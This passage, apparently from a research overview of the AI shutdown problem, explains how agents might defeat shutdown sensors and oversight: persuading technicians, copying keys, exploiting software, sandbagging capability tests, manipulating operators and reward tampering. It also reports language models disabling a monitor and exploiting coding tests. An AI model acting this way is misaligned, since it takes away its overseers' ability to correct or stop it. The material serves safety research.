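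Both entries leave a role for barriers. Yudkowsky proposes first designing the agent on the assumption that every barrier will fail, then assuming that this design has failed too and adding barriers that would prevent a catastrophe if the agent's powers are realistic. Arbital gives the example of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and compares such measures to the containment building around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build it in case the core melts, though they do not expect that to happen. On this view, an attempt to tamper with a shutdown sensor should surprise the designers and lead them to look for the assumption that failed, even if the sensor survives.

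This argument is persuasive as an order of priorities but weaker as a reason to discount barriers, because nobody yet knows how to follow the principle fully. Arbital calls its implementation a major open problem. Simple patches for the AI's reason to stay on replace one problem with another. For example, if designers make the AI want the button pressed whenever the operators want to press it, the AI gains by changing what the operators want.

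### How large a gap a barrier must withstand

In the discussion beneath Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one commenter doubted that designers need to plan for such extremes. The commenter asked whether a system made of many AI components had to stay safe if only one became omniscient. The commenter thought this would be desirable but ambitious, and did not expect huge differences in power to go unnoticed in normal operation. The commenter also thought designers could work out fairly precisely how large a difference was tolerable. Someone replied that a system that becomes unsafe when one part gets too far ahead should detect this, then limit that part or suspend itself, and asked what would keep the system safe otherwise. Someone also pointed out in a further comment that the first commenter had said the scenario was unlikely but had not said it was safe.

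For a shutdown sensor, the relevant gap is between the agent and everything that guards the sensor, including programs, hardware and people. The first commenter's point also applies here. A barrier has to withstand only the agents that builders put behind it. But someone must know the barrier's limit, measure how close the agent is to it, and stop or restrict the agent in time.

It is difficult to measure how well a barrier will hold when models' abilities change fast. Anthropic reports that within one year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. A builder who rated a barrier against the earlier models would have badly overestimated its strength against the later ones. An agent also has a reason to do badly on a capability test if it expects a good score to lead to tougher barriers.

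### Small costs for the defender, vast costs for the attacker

Cryptography is the best counterexample to the claim that capability makes every attack feasible. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A machine testing a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to test them all. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so ten more bits cancel out a thousandfold increase in computing power.

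Using a longer key takes the defender very little extra computation. AES scrambles a message in repeated rounds, ten for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key, so the longer key requires 40% more rounds but multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹²⁸. Even with a 128-bit key, a single guess is so unlikely to succeed that a gain of 10³⁰ adds only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to the agent's expected value in the decision rule.

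These figures hold only if guessing is the best available attack. A new idea can help an attacker far more than a faster machine, and AI systems have begun to produce such ideas. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, survived two years of expert review as a candidate US standard. Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a hidden symmetry that weakened it. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

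According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by a cryptography researcher, the attack applied known tools more thoroughly than people had and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. That fits the critics' claim that greater capability widens the search. Yet the attack still takes exponentially longer as keys grow, and doubling HAWK's key size would restore its original security. Larger keys would also have removed much of the efficiency that made the scheme appealing. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from the standards process.

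AES held up better. The new attack works on seven of its ten rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the victim, both far from practical. The same model did much better against LEA, a cipher for small devices. It broke 13 of LEA's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack needed 2⁸⁶ units of work. The full cipher remains unbroken, with the other 11 rounds as its safety margin.

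### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

Later in 2026, AI systems also found flaws in cryptography that people rely on. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. A day later, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

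In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics.

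Anthropic had separately published a theoretical result on lattices, the grid-like structures used in some of the newer cryptographic schemes. Matishak and Martin (2026) quote the company in *Feds* as saying that the result has no practical consequences for today's systems but does "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices."

AI has therefore weakened some deployed cryptography, but there is no public evidence of a practical break of a full, current standard. Builders of shutdown sensors cannot tell from this evidence whether their signature scheme is among those weakened, but they can at least make it replaceable. According to Matishak and Martin, the US National Security Agency warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to lasting vulnerabilities and costly hardware replacement. A sensor with its signature scheme built permanently into a chip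 is the kind of fixed barrier that the critics have in mind.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* goes further and suggests that AI has a real chance of proving every relevant algorithm breakable. The cryptographer's post describes symmetric ciphers as robust because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key methods, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, are more at risk because they depend on a few neatly structured problems that relatively few people have studied.

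The same builder can install both ends of a shutdown sensor's channel, so the sensor needs neither public-key methods nor a cipher. The builder could load the same long list of random 128-bit numbers into the sensor and the machine before the agent has access to either. While the button is unpressed, the sensor sends the next number every second, and the machine stops if the right number doesn't arrive on time. An agent that controls the cable but has never seen the list can only guess, with a chance of about 3 in 10³⁹ each time. No advance in mathematics would improve those odds, provided the numbers come from a physically random source rather than a program whose rule the agent could work out. A list for one year would take up about half a gigabyte.

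### Keys, people, surroundings and software

The list of random numbers secures the cable, so the agent has to attack one end of the cable instead. If it can read the machine's memory, it can copy the list and supply the right numbers after someone presses the button. It might also get the list from the technician who loaded it, or persuade the operator not to press the button. It could even put a wedge under the button to stop the contact from closing, and the sensor would keep sending correct numbers. As with the tagged diamond, these attacks would defeat the purpose of the sensor without breaking the cryptography.

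Software errors are another way to break in, and AI systems have become very good at finding them. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software researchers pointed it at, including several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. The flaws in those libraries were mistakes in how programmers had implemented the algorithms.

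Mistakes can also enter when designers combine sound parts into a larger scheme. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose and test attacks on published schemes, then reviewed the results. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims, while three other targets withstood the attacks. One of the failures was a commitment scheme, which is supposed to fix a message in advance, like a sealed envelope, but could be opened to reveal any message. Another scheme computed the same short fingerprint for two different readable messages. When a signature covers only the fingerprint, a signature on one of these messages is also valid for the other, which would be disastrous if the two were "pressed" and "not pressed". Naskrecki found that each failure lay in how the scheme was built on its mathematical assumption, so a scheme could give no protection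 even if the underlying problem was as hard as believed.

The agent will choose whichever route gives it the best expected result. Suppose forging a message is practically impossible, but the agent has a 0.02 chance of talking a technician into disabling the sensor. With the gain of 10,000 from the earlier sensor example, it will try a route if the chance of success is above about 0.006, so it approaches the technician, and a longer key would not change that.

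### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before the agent does. Suppose the software around a sensor starts with some number of independent flaws. The defender finds and repairs each one with some probability. The agent, which needs only one exploitable flaw, then finds each remaining flaw with some probability.

| Flaws at the start | Defender's chance of repairing each | Agent's chance of finding each survivor | Agent's chance of getting in |
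|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

If only the agent improves, its chance rises from 0.64 to 0.85. If the defender also improves, from repairing 90% of flaws to repairing 99%, the agent's chance falls to 0.17. Reducing the number of flaws from 20 to two has about the same effect. A shutdown receiver has a simple job, so its builders can keep the program short and may be able to prove mathematically that it does what they specified. The cryptographer cautions in the post that such proofs depend heavily on the wording of the claim to be proved, and that checking this wording often requires a human expert.

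Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic says language models now find so many bugs that the people who assess and fix them struggle to keep up. Replacing cryptography takes even longer. The attack on HAWK took less than three days to find, while a June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

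Defending a shutdown sensor is also harder when the agent is the most capable model available. Ordinary security teams, such as a bank's, can often use the same model as their attackers, or a better one, but the agent's overseers must either rely on a weaker model or ask a copy of the agent to inspect its own restraints. A copy may find every flaw, but if it shares the agent's goals, it has a reason not to report them all. The overseers do have some advantages, since they can inspect the system before connecting the agent, limit what the agent sees, and take as long as they like before switching it on.

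### When the argument holds

The critics' conclusion follows if G stays positive and the agent can become capable enough that its best route satisfies p > (L + C)/(G + L) before anyone strengthens the barrier or restricts the agent. The chance of success, p, need not approach 1. If G has no upper limit but L and C do, any p that stays above a fixed positive level will eventually be enough.

Many physical and human barriers are likely to meet these conditions when the gain is large. Their builders cannot count the routes around them, searching for one takes little effort, and an agent that learns to persuade people or exploit software improves its chances on many routes at once. Everitt and colleagues' expectation is reasonable for such barriers.

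A barrier can keep pace if every useful route passes through it and the defender can raise the agent's costs faster than growing capability lowers them, as with longer keys. It can also hold without upgrades if the best route's chance of success has a ceiling and the agent's gain is limited enough to keep it below the threshold. With L = 50 and free attempts, for example, a ceiling of 0.01 deters any agent whose gain is below 4,950. Otherwise, builders have to measure the agent's abilities accurately and either strengthen the barrier or stop using the agent before it crosses the threshold.

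Cryptography can meet the first of these standards for the cable between a button and a machine, but the button, the people around it and the software at each end need separate protection. No known method of protecting them makes an attacker's work grow exponentially with the defender's effort.

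## Utility indifference: making shutdown worth as much as continuing

The barriers around a button and its operators may not hold as the agent becomes more capable, so designers can try to remove the agent's incentive to get past them. Utility indifference, the first algorithm of this kind, keeps the agent's ordinary goal unchanged and adjusts only the utility it assigns to shutdown.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the idea with a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint that it is turning against people. A highly intelligent AI would treat this as a minor obstacle and would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if the AI valued its destruction exactly as much as a successful rebellion, seizing the explosives would gain it nothing and add a step that might go wrong. Armstrong expected such an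 AI to leave the explosives alone because that plan is easier, and the guard could then destroy it.

Armstrong's method requires access to the AI's utility function but no understanding of it. Builders who instead set the value of destruction equal to the value of rebellion directly would need to know what rebellion is worth to the AI, and if they knew that, they could simply make rebellion worthless.

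### The compensating term

The method starts with a utility function u and an event X that triggers shutdown. Armstrong groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Each group E then splits into E₁, the worlds where X happens, and E₀, the worlds where it does not. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two sets, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The new utility function v equals u everywhere except in E₁, where

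v(world) = u(world) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The average of v over E₁ is therefore U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which equals U(E₀). Since both sets now have the same average, making X more or less likely doesn't change the agent's expected utility.

For example, an agent that keeps running might be equally likely to complete a project worth 120 or one worth 80, so U(E₀) = 100. If X shuts it down, it might be equally likely to save its files, worth 20, or lose them, worth 0, so U(E₁) = 10. The correction is −10 + 100 = 90, which raises the two shutdown outcomes to 110 and 90. Their average is 100, so the agent expects 100 whether the chance of shutdown is 0.1 or 0.9. Once shutdown begins, it still prefers saving its files to losing them, because the correction adds the same amount to both outcomes.

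Soares and colleagues adapted the correction to their two-action model. For each first action, they take the utility the agent expects if the button is not pressed, subtract the utility it expects if the button is pressed, and add the difference to the value of shutdown. In the earlier example, the agent could cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.2 by giving up 10 units of utility. Without the correction, it expected 72 from interfering and 50 from leaving the button alone. With the correction, it expects 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 90 from interfering and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 from leaving the button alone. They proved that such an agent shuts down when it observes a press and will not give up any ordinary utility to change the chance of one.

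A fixed payment for shutting down is less reliable. If the agent could also raise the chance of a press to 0.8 at the same cost of 10, any payment between about 73 and 107 would deter both kinds of interference. If interfering cost only 1, that range would narrow to between about 97 and 101. The value of continuing also changes over time. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is indifferent at first but then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. The correction therefore has to follow the agent's current expectations.

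### Why capability should not matter

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents such corrections as tools for controlling agents "of arbitrary power and intelligence". Once G is zero, an agent following the decision rule has no reason to tamper, however likely tampering is to succeed. The equality also holds for any utility function, including one too complicated for people to understand.

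However, the correction must use the agent's own probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that if the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, designers have to apply these methods to the agent's model. A correction based on the designers' better information could leave the agent with something to gain from tampering.

The main example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and it later earns a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half the visitors are old enough, and a visitor's appearance is a reliable guide two-thirds of the time. A human checks 1% of visitors, and the robot loses 1 if it gave that person the wrong status. The robot expects about 0.50 per visitor if it goes by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it falsifies the signal its later reward depends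 on.

The correction is an extra reward that the robot gets when it moves from the door to the bar, and it cancels the reward the robot expects from drinks. Only the penalties then affect what the robot does at the door. It expects to lose 1/300 per visitor if it judges visitors by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it judges by appearance. At the bar, it still serves people who have wristbands.

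Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the correction "isn't stable", because an agent would expect to gain or lose nothing by deleting it. They suggest cancelling all but a small fraction of the later reward, which should make the correction more stable and probably preserve the intended behavior. In the wristband example, that fraction must be below about 0.0034, or the extra drink sales will outweigh the penalties at the door.

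Armstrong's 2010 paper raises a similar concern about agents that redesign themselves. Armstrong expected an indifferent agent to replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, unless it had a special reason not to, such as a threat from someone who destroys indifferent AIs. But the agent might make other changes that defeat the purpose, such as placing more value on rebellion in situations the correction does not cover. The argument that capability does not matter therefore assumes that the correction survives any change the agent makes to itself.

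### No reason to maintain the off-switch

The theorem showing that an agent will not sacrifice anything to prevent a press of the shutdown button also implies that it will not sacrifice anything to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button, but it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so.

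Suppose the agent expects its work to be worth 100 if it writes software that obeys the shutdown button, and 100.01 if it writes software that ignores the button. The builders value a safe shutdown at 0 and one that leaves the machinery running at −1,000,000. The correction makes shutdown worth as much as continuing, so it adds 100 to the value of shutdown with the obedient software and 1,000,100.01 with the other, which cancels the whole penalty. The agent therefore values the two options at 100 and 100.01 and chooses the software that ignores the button.

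*Utility indifference*, an online reference entry with the same title as Armstrong's paper, identifies the subtracted shutdown utility as a warning sign, citing the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." Soares and colleagues note that another version by Armstrong avoids this failure but still makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

An indifferent agent will not spend effort cutting a sensor's wire, but it also has no reason to replace a corroded wire or make sure that agents it builds respond to the sensor. Soares and colleagues wanted agents to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and to preserve people's ability to shut the system down as it changes. Thorstad leaves these requirements out of the shutdown problem. The narrower problem is useful for theory, but anyone who operates a sensor for years will need both repair and preservation.

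The correction can also create a new reason to tamper. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts as if nobody will press the button, because it values a press at whatever it expects to get without one. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads.

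If a device already presses the button after heads, the same reasoning gives the agent an incentive to disable it, because the agent expects 0 with the device and 5 without it. Operators may behave like that device, because they have the most reason to stop an agent with a faulty goal when it is about to achieve that goal. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent would then have an incentive to change the operators.

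Armstrong recommended using a quantum measurement as the event X, partly because its probability stays fixed whatever the agent does. If X is instead a button press by someone watching the agent, its probability can depend on the agent's behavior. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. Reward designs based on causal paths develop that idea further.

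### Carey's shutdown games

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests whether a shutdown button protects people from an agent whose reward function contains a mistake. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximize a person's reward while learning what that reward is from the person's behavior. An agent with a correct model has a reason to follow instructions, because they carry information about what the person values. In Carey's test, the agent's reward function is correct with probability 0.9 and has a sign error with probability 0.1.

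The agent chooses between a cautious action worth 1 to the person and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value applies. Because of the sign error, a faulty agent evaluates the −50 as +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. This harmful case has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lowers the person's expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected value.

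A shutdown request after the risky action does not help if the agent decides whether to comply, because the faulty agent refuses. Carey then considers an agent with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told. The person orders the cautious action, then orders shutdown if the agent reaches the "button state" that follows the risky action. A working agent earns 1, and a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

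The hard-coded rule fails if the agent can reach the harmful outcome without passing through the button state. Carey tries two remedies. The first, a large reward for shutting down, leads even a working agent to shut down, so the agent produces nothing of value. The second is a simple form of utility indifference, which gives the agent a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would otherwise expect from the button state onward.

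| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does | Best expected value for the person |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky action | Negative |
| Button, but the agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | Negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Stops | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, with a way around | Avoids the button state | Negative |
| Large reward for shutdown | Stops, as does a working agent | 0 |
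| Indifference, and the way around costs a little | Stops | 0.9 |
| Indifference, and the way around pays a little | Avoids the button state | Negative |

In the last two games, a trivial change in the agent's reward determines whether the button works. Carey considers a small benefit just as realistic as a small cost, because an agent might find another use for the button's physical parts or computing resources. The same games can describe an agent that removes the parts of itself that carry out shutdown, so this form of indifference also fails to make an agent preserve shutdown behavior in the agents it builds.

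Carey and Everitt later constructed an example in which an indifferent agent slightly increases its ordinary reward by manipulating the operator, then obeys the resulting instruction. The operator's expected value is −1/4, compared with 0 from shutting the agent down. Carey and Everitt also proved that utility indifference can work under certain conditions, including that the agent's pursuit of its ordinary goal never stops people from requesting shutdown when they need it and always leaves the agent able to comply. These conditions rule out the harmful, reward-increasing interference that defeats the button in Carey's last game.

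### When tampering pays for itself

The decision rule, pG − (1 − p)L − C > 0, generalizes Carey's result. Under exact indifference, G is zero because continued operation is worth no more to the agent than shutdown. If humans respond to tampering only by shutting the agent down, L is also zero because the agent loses nothing by being shut down. The rule then reduces to −C > 0, so the agent tampers exactly when C is negative, meaning the attempt itself benefits the agent.

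The table compares an ordinary agent with an indifferent one when tampering has a 0.2 chance of success. In the lower two rows, the sensor contains parts worth 1 more to the agent than the effort of removing them.

| Agent | G | L | C | Value of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 50 | 10 | −30 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Ordinary, useful parts | 100 | 50 | −1 | −19 |
| Indifferent, useful parts | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

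Fear of shutdown keeps the ordinary agent from taking the sensor's useful parts, but it does not deter the indifferent agent. The indifferent agent takes the parts and so disables the sensor, even though it has no interest in blinding it. Lowering its chance of success, p, would not help, because p no longer affects its decision.

A harsher shutdown would not deter the agent either, because the correction cancels any penalty attached to shutdown. To deter tampering, a penalty has to apply while the agent keeps running. For example, operators could take away resources that the agent values at 10. If they catch half of all tampering attempts, the agent expects to lose 5 and gain 1 by tampering, so it leaves the sensor alone.

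Builders can also keep C positive, which is much easier than making it exceed a large gain. They can build the sensor from parts that the agent has no use for, fasten them securely, or supply better parts elsewhere. A more capable agent will need less effort to remove a sensor, but this alone can only bring C closer to zero. C becomes negative if the agent finds a use for what it removes, and a more capable agent is likely to find more uses. Software sensors are vulnerable too. An agent assigned to cut a server's running costs could delete the program that listens for a shutdown signal to free the memory it uses.

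### When every option is equally good

Carey also considers giving the agent, on shutdown, a reward equal to what it would expect to receive by avoiding shutdown altogether. This reward would include anything the agent could gain by bypassing the button. But if designers keep the agent exactly indifferent at every moment, its options will often tie for the highest value. Whether it disables the sensor could then depend on a rounding error or the order in which a program lists its options.

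Having the agent defer to the human whenever its options are tied would defeat the purpose of building an autonomous agent. Carey points out that the agent would be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative whenever shutdown was available, so it would need instructions all the time. Carey left the problem unresolved, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats designing a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved problem.

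### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) breaks the tie with a small bonus. In a version revised in August 2026, Hudson lets the agent refuse a shutdown request, or any other change to its goal, without losing reward. The agent then has no reason to give up reward for another way to prevent one. Next, Hudson rewards each action according to what it would earn under the original goal if the agent refused, even if the agent accepts. Accepting earns a bonus, δ.

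Hudson illustrates this with an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. One square on its path may send a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables that square. In the table, the values are invented and δ is 0.1.

| Action | Original value | Transformed value |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the square first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
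| Disable the square first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts a request if one arrives. Hudson proved that the transformation works for almost any goal that does not include its own preservation, and that it does not reduce the agent's performance when no request arrives.

The transformation does not solve the problem of tampering that benefits the agent. If disabling the square raised the agent's reward by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 1, disabling the square and choosing to accept requests would be worth 10.6, more than going directly. The agent would still earn the bonus, because δ rewards choosing to accept requests, even if none arrives. Hudson notes that the transformation does not strictly discourage tampering that leaves the agent's reward unchanged, so builders should make disruption lower the reward at least slightly. Hudson also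 recognizes that an agent may prevent shutdown unintentionally while doing something else.

Hudson adds a penalty for creating other agents that would resist correction. The penalty exceeds the range of possible action values, so no advantage from creating such an agent can outweigh it. This addresses the heavy-machinery problem, but designers must identify which actions create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

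Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected this intention in their reasoning. When the models were told to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still exploited the tests in about 90% of cases. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to have a more robust effect but has not yet tested this on language models.

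*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent a direct reason to keep its off-switch working. It replaces the single reward with five, ranked in this order: deferring to humans, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The second reward is a penalty equal to the change in the predicted chance that the switch works. Taking parts from a sensor would therefore incur a penalty even if the parts helped the agent with its task.

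Nayebi proved that, in a one-round game, the best policy is to wait for human approval and leave the switch's chance of working unchanged. Another theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation for agents that act over many steps and create other agents, even if the agent has learned the five rewards imperfectly.

The ranking relies on giving higher-ranked rewards much larger weights, so a task benefit can still outweigh a very small amount of damage to the switch. With a weight of 1,000 on preserving the switch, an action certain to disable it carries a penalty of 1,000. An action that reduces its chance of working by 0.001 carries a penalty of 1, which a task benefit of 2 would outweigh unless another reward also discouraged the action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a stricter ranking, in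 which no amount of a lower-ranked value can compensate for losing any of a higher-ranked one. The aim is to make blocking a requested shutdown always worse than some other available action.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) abandons indifference and, like Goldstein and Robinson's earlier proposal, makes shutdown the agent's primary goal. The agent works inside the inner of two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), and its off-switch lies between the two. If it can't reach the switch, it pursues a secondary goal of being helpful. Builders make the inner sandbox just weak enough that an agent with any dangerous ability could escape it and switch itself off.

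Silencing a shutdown sensor would work against such an agent's primary goal, so G would be negative. Carey's large reward for shutdown made the agent useless because it could always collect the reward, whereas Conitzer's agent can do so only once it becomes dangerously capable. Builders must therefore correctly judge which abilities are dangerous and how strong to make the inner sandbox. Conitzer warns that they may be tempted to strengthen it each time the agent escapes and shuts itself down, until even an agent with dangerous abilities can't reach the switch. People might also come to depend on an agent that later succeeds in turning itself off.

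## Reward designs that take the sensor out of what the agent optimizes

Utility indifference compensates the agent for being shut down. Designers can also try to define the agent's reward so that nothing the agent does to the sensor can increase that reward. Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to compare several such designs for reinforcement learning. These diagrams show the agent's actions, its rewards and the relevant parts of the world as points, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it can directly affect.

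Altering a sensor can be an instrumental goal only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions through the sensor to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that altering the sensor would increase the reward, because the diagram shows what can affect what but not by how much. If every path from the sensor to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to alter the sensor is to make it more informative, for example by wiping a dirty lens.

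### Two routes to reward in a gridworld

The main example is a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. The reward function, which calculates the reward from the state of the grid, has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1. Each setting has its own tile, and stepping on the tile flips the setting. The function at first wrongly rewards rocks, but a user standing on the grid corrects it if the agent passes by.

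The agent's moves can change the reward by changing where the diamonds are (the intended path) or by changing a setting (the tampering path). An ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses both paths. It makes both settings +1, then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At each step, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them with its current reward function, even if that function will change later. This removes the direct causal link from the function's later settings to reward. The agent might score better if the current settings were different, but it can't change them because they were fixed before it acted.

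The settings can still affect the agent's reward indirectly. If they change, the agent will later pursue something else, which affects how many rocks end up in the goal area, and its current reward function counts those rocks. An agent that plans for this has a reason to preserve its current function. In the gridworld, it gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the setting tiles. It leaves its reward function alone but also evades correction, so this version is a poor choice wherever people need to correct or stop the agent.

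The agent can instead plan as if its current reward function will determine all its later actions, which removes the longer path from its calculations. This agent sets out for the rocks, makes no effort to avoid the user, and gathers diamonds once the user has corrected it. It may waste some work, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out.

Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores the state of the world rather than its own future contents. The first assumption could fail if other people can read the function, since the agent might then rewrite the function to convince them it will cooperate. An agent that plans for changes also needs a function that carries no information about how the world works, or it might alter the function to learn from the user's reaction.

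*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a small experiment with a different version of the gridworld. The reward function correctly rewards diamonds at first, but there are more rocks than diamonds, and the agent can push a word that changes which of them counts. An ordinary agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. The alternative agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could deliver, and at each step it maximized whichever the current function rewarded. It collected less reward than the ordinary agent but was much better at gathering diamonds.

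### Safely interruptible agents

The idea of ignoring later changes comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on safely interruptible agents. Everitt and colleagues describe such an agent as acting in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong did not spell out how this affects the agent's incentives, but the causal diagrams make the effect easier to see.

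Suppose an agent can collect one diamond at each of ten steps, and it expects operators to stop it after the fifth. Covering the shutdown sensor takes one step. If the agent plans for the shutdown, it counts nine diamonds for covering the sensor and five for leaving it alone, so it covers the sensor. If it plans as if no shutdown will come, it counts nine diamonds for covering the sensor and ten for leaving it alone, so it leaves the sensor alone. The operators then stop it after the fifth step, when it has five diamonds.

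This also avoids the incentive that utility indifference created in the coin-toss example, where the agent built an arm to press the button after tails. An agent that plans as if the button has no effect expects 5 with or without the arm, because the coin still lands heads half the time. It won't build the arm if doing so reduces that value even slightly.

Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of standard learning algorithms suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore interruptions, while some forms of SARSA may naturally plan for them. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will follow it with the best action it knows. SARSA uses the action that actually comes next, which may be one that an interruption forces on the agent.

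An agent that ignores interruptions also won't prepare for them, so, like an indifferent agent, it has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let people change it. For a shutdown sensor, letting people intervene has to come first, so someone other than the agent must look after the sensor.

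### Learning from feedback the agent cannot steer

Designers may want an agent that plans for correction without resisting it. For such an agent, Everitt and colleagues consider learning processes whose expected result does not depend on the agent's actions.

A direct learner treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and what the user says or does as evidence about it. The agent's actions can't change the function, so it can gain only by getting better evidence. In the gridworld, if the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. Designers have to specify how the evidence relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the relationship from experience. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

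A counterfactual learner works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then maximizes that function. In the gridworld, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The agent must reliably predict what would have happened, but designers don't have to specify how a user's behavior reveals their wishes.

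Both designs also assume that the user's feedback or the resulting reward function affects the world only through the agent and reveals nothing about how the world works. Even then, the agent may seek more information than people wish to give. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

The counterfactual design has a weakness when used for shutdown, because the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. Operators often have the most reason to press a shutdown button because of something the agent has just done, and the harmless policy would not have provoked that press. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining designs, so that the agent learns in one of these ways but ignores any future change to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace it without the agent resisting.

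### Faking what the reward function sees

An agent can falsify the information a reward function uses without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. Special tiles let it add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. The tampering path runs from the agent's move to how its view depends on the world, then through the view to the reward.

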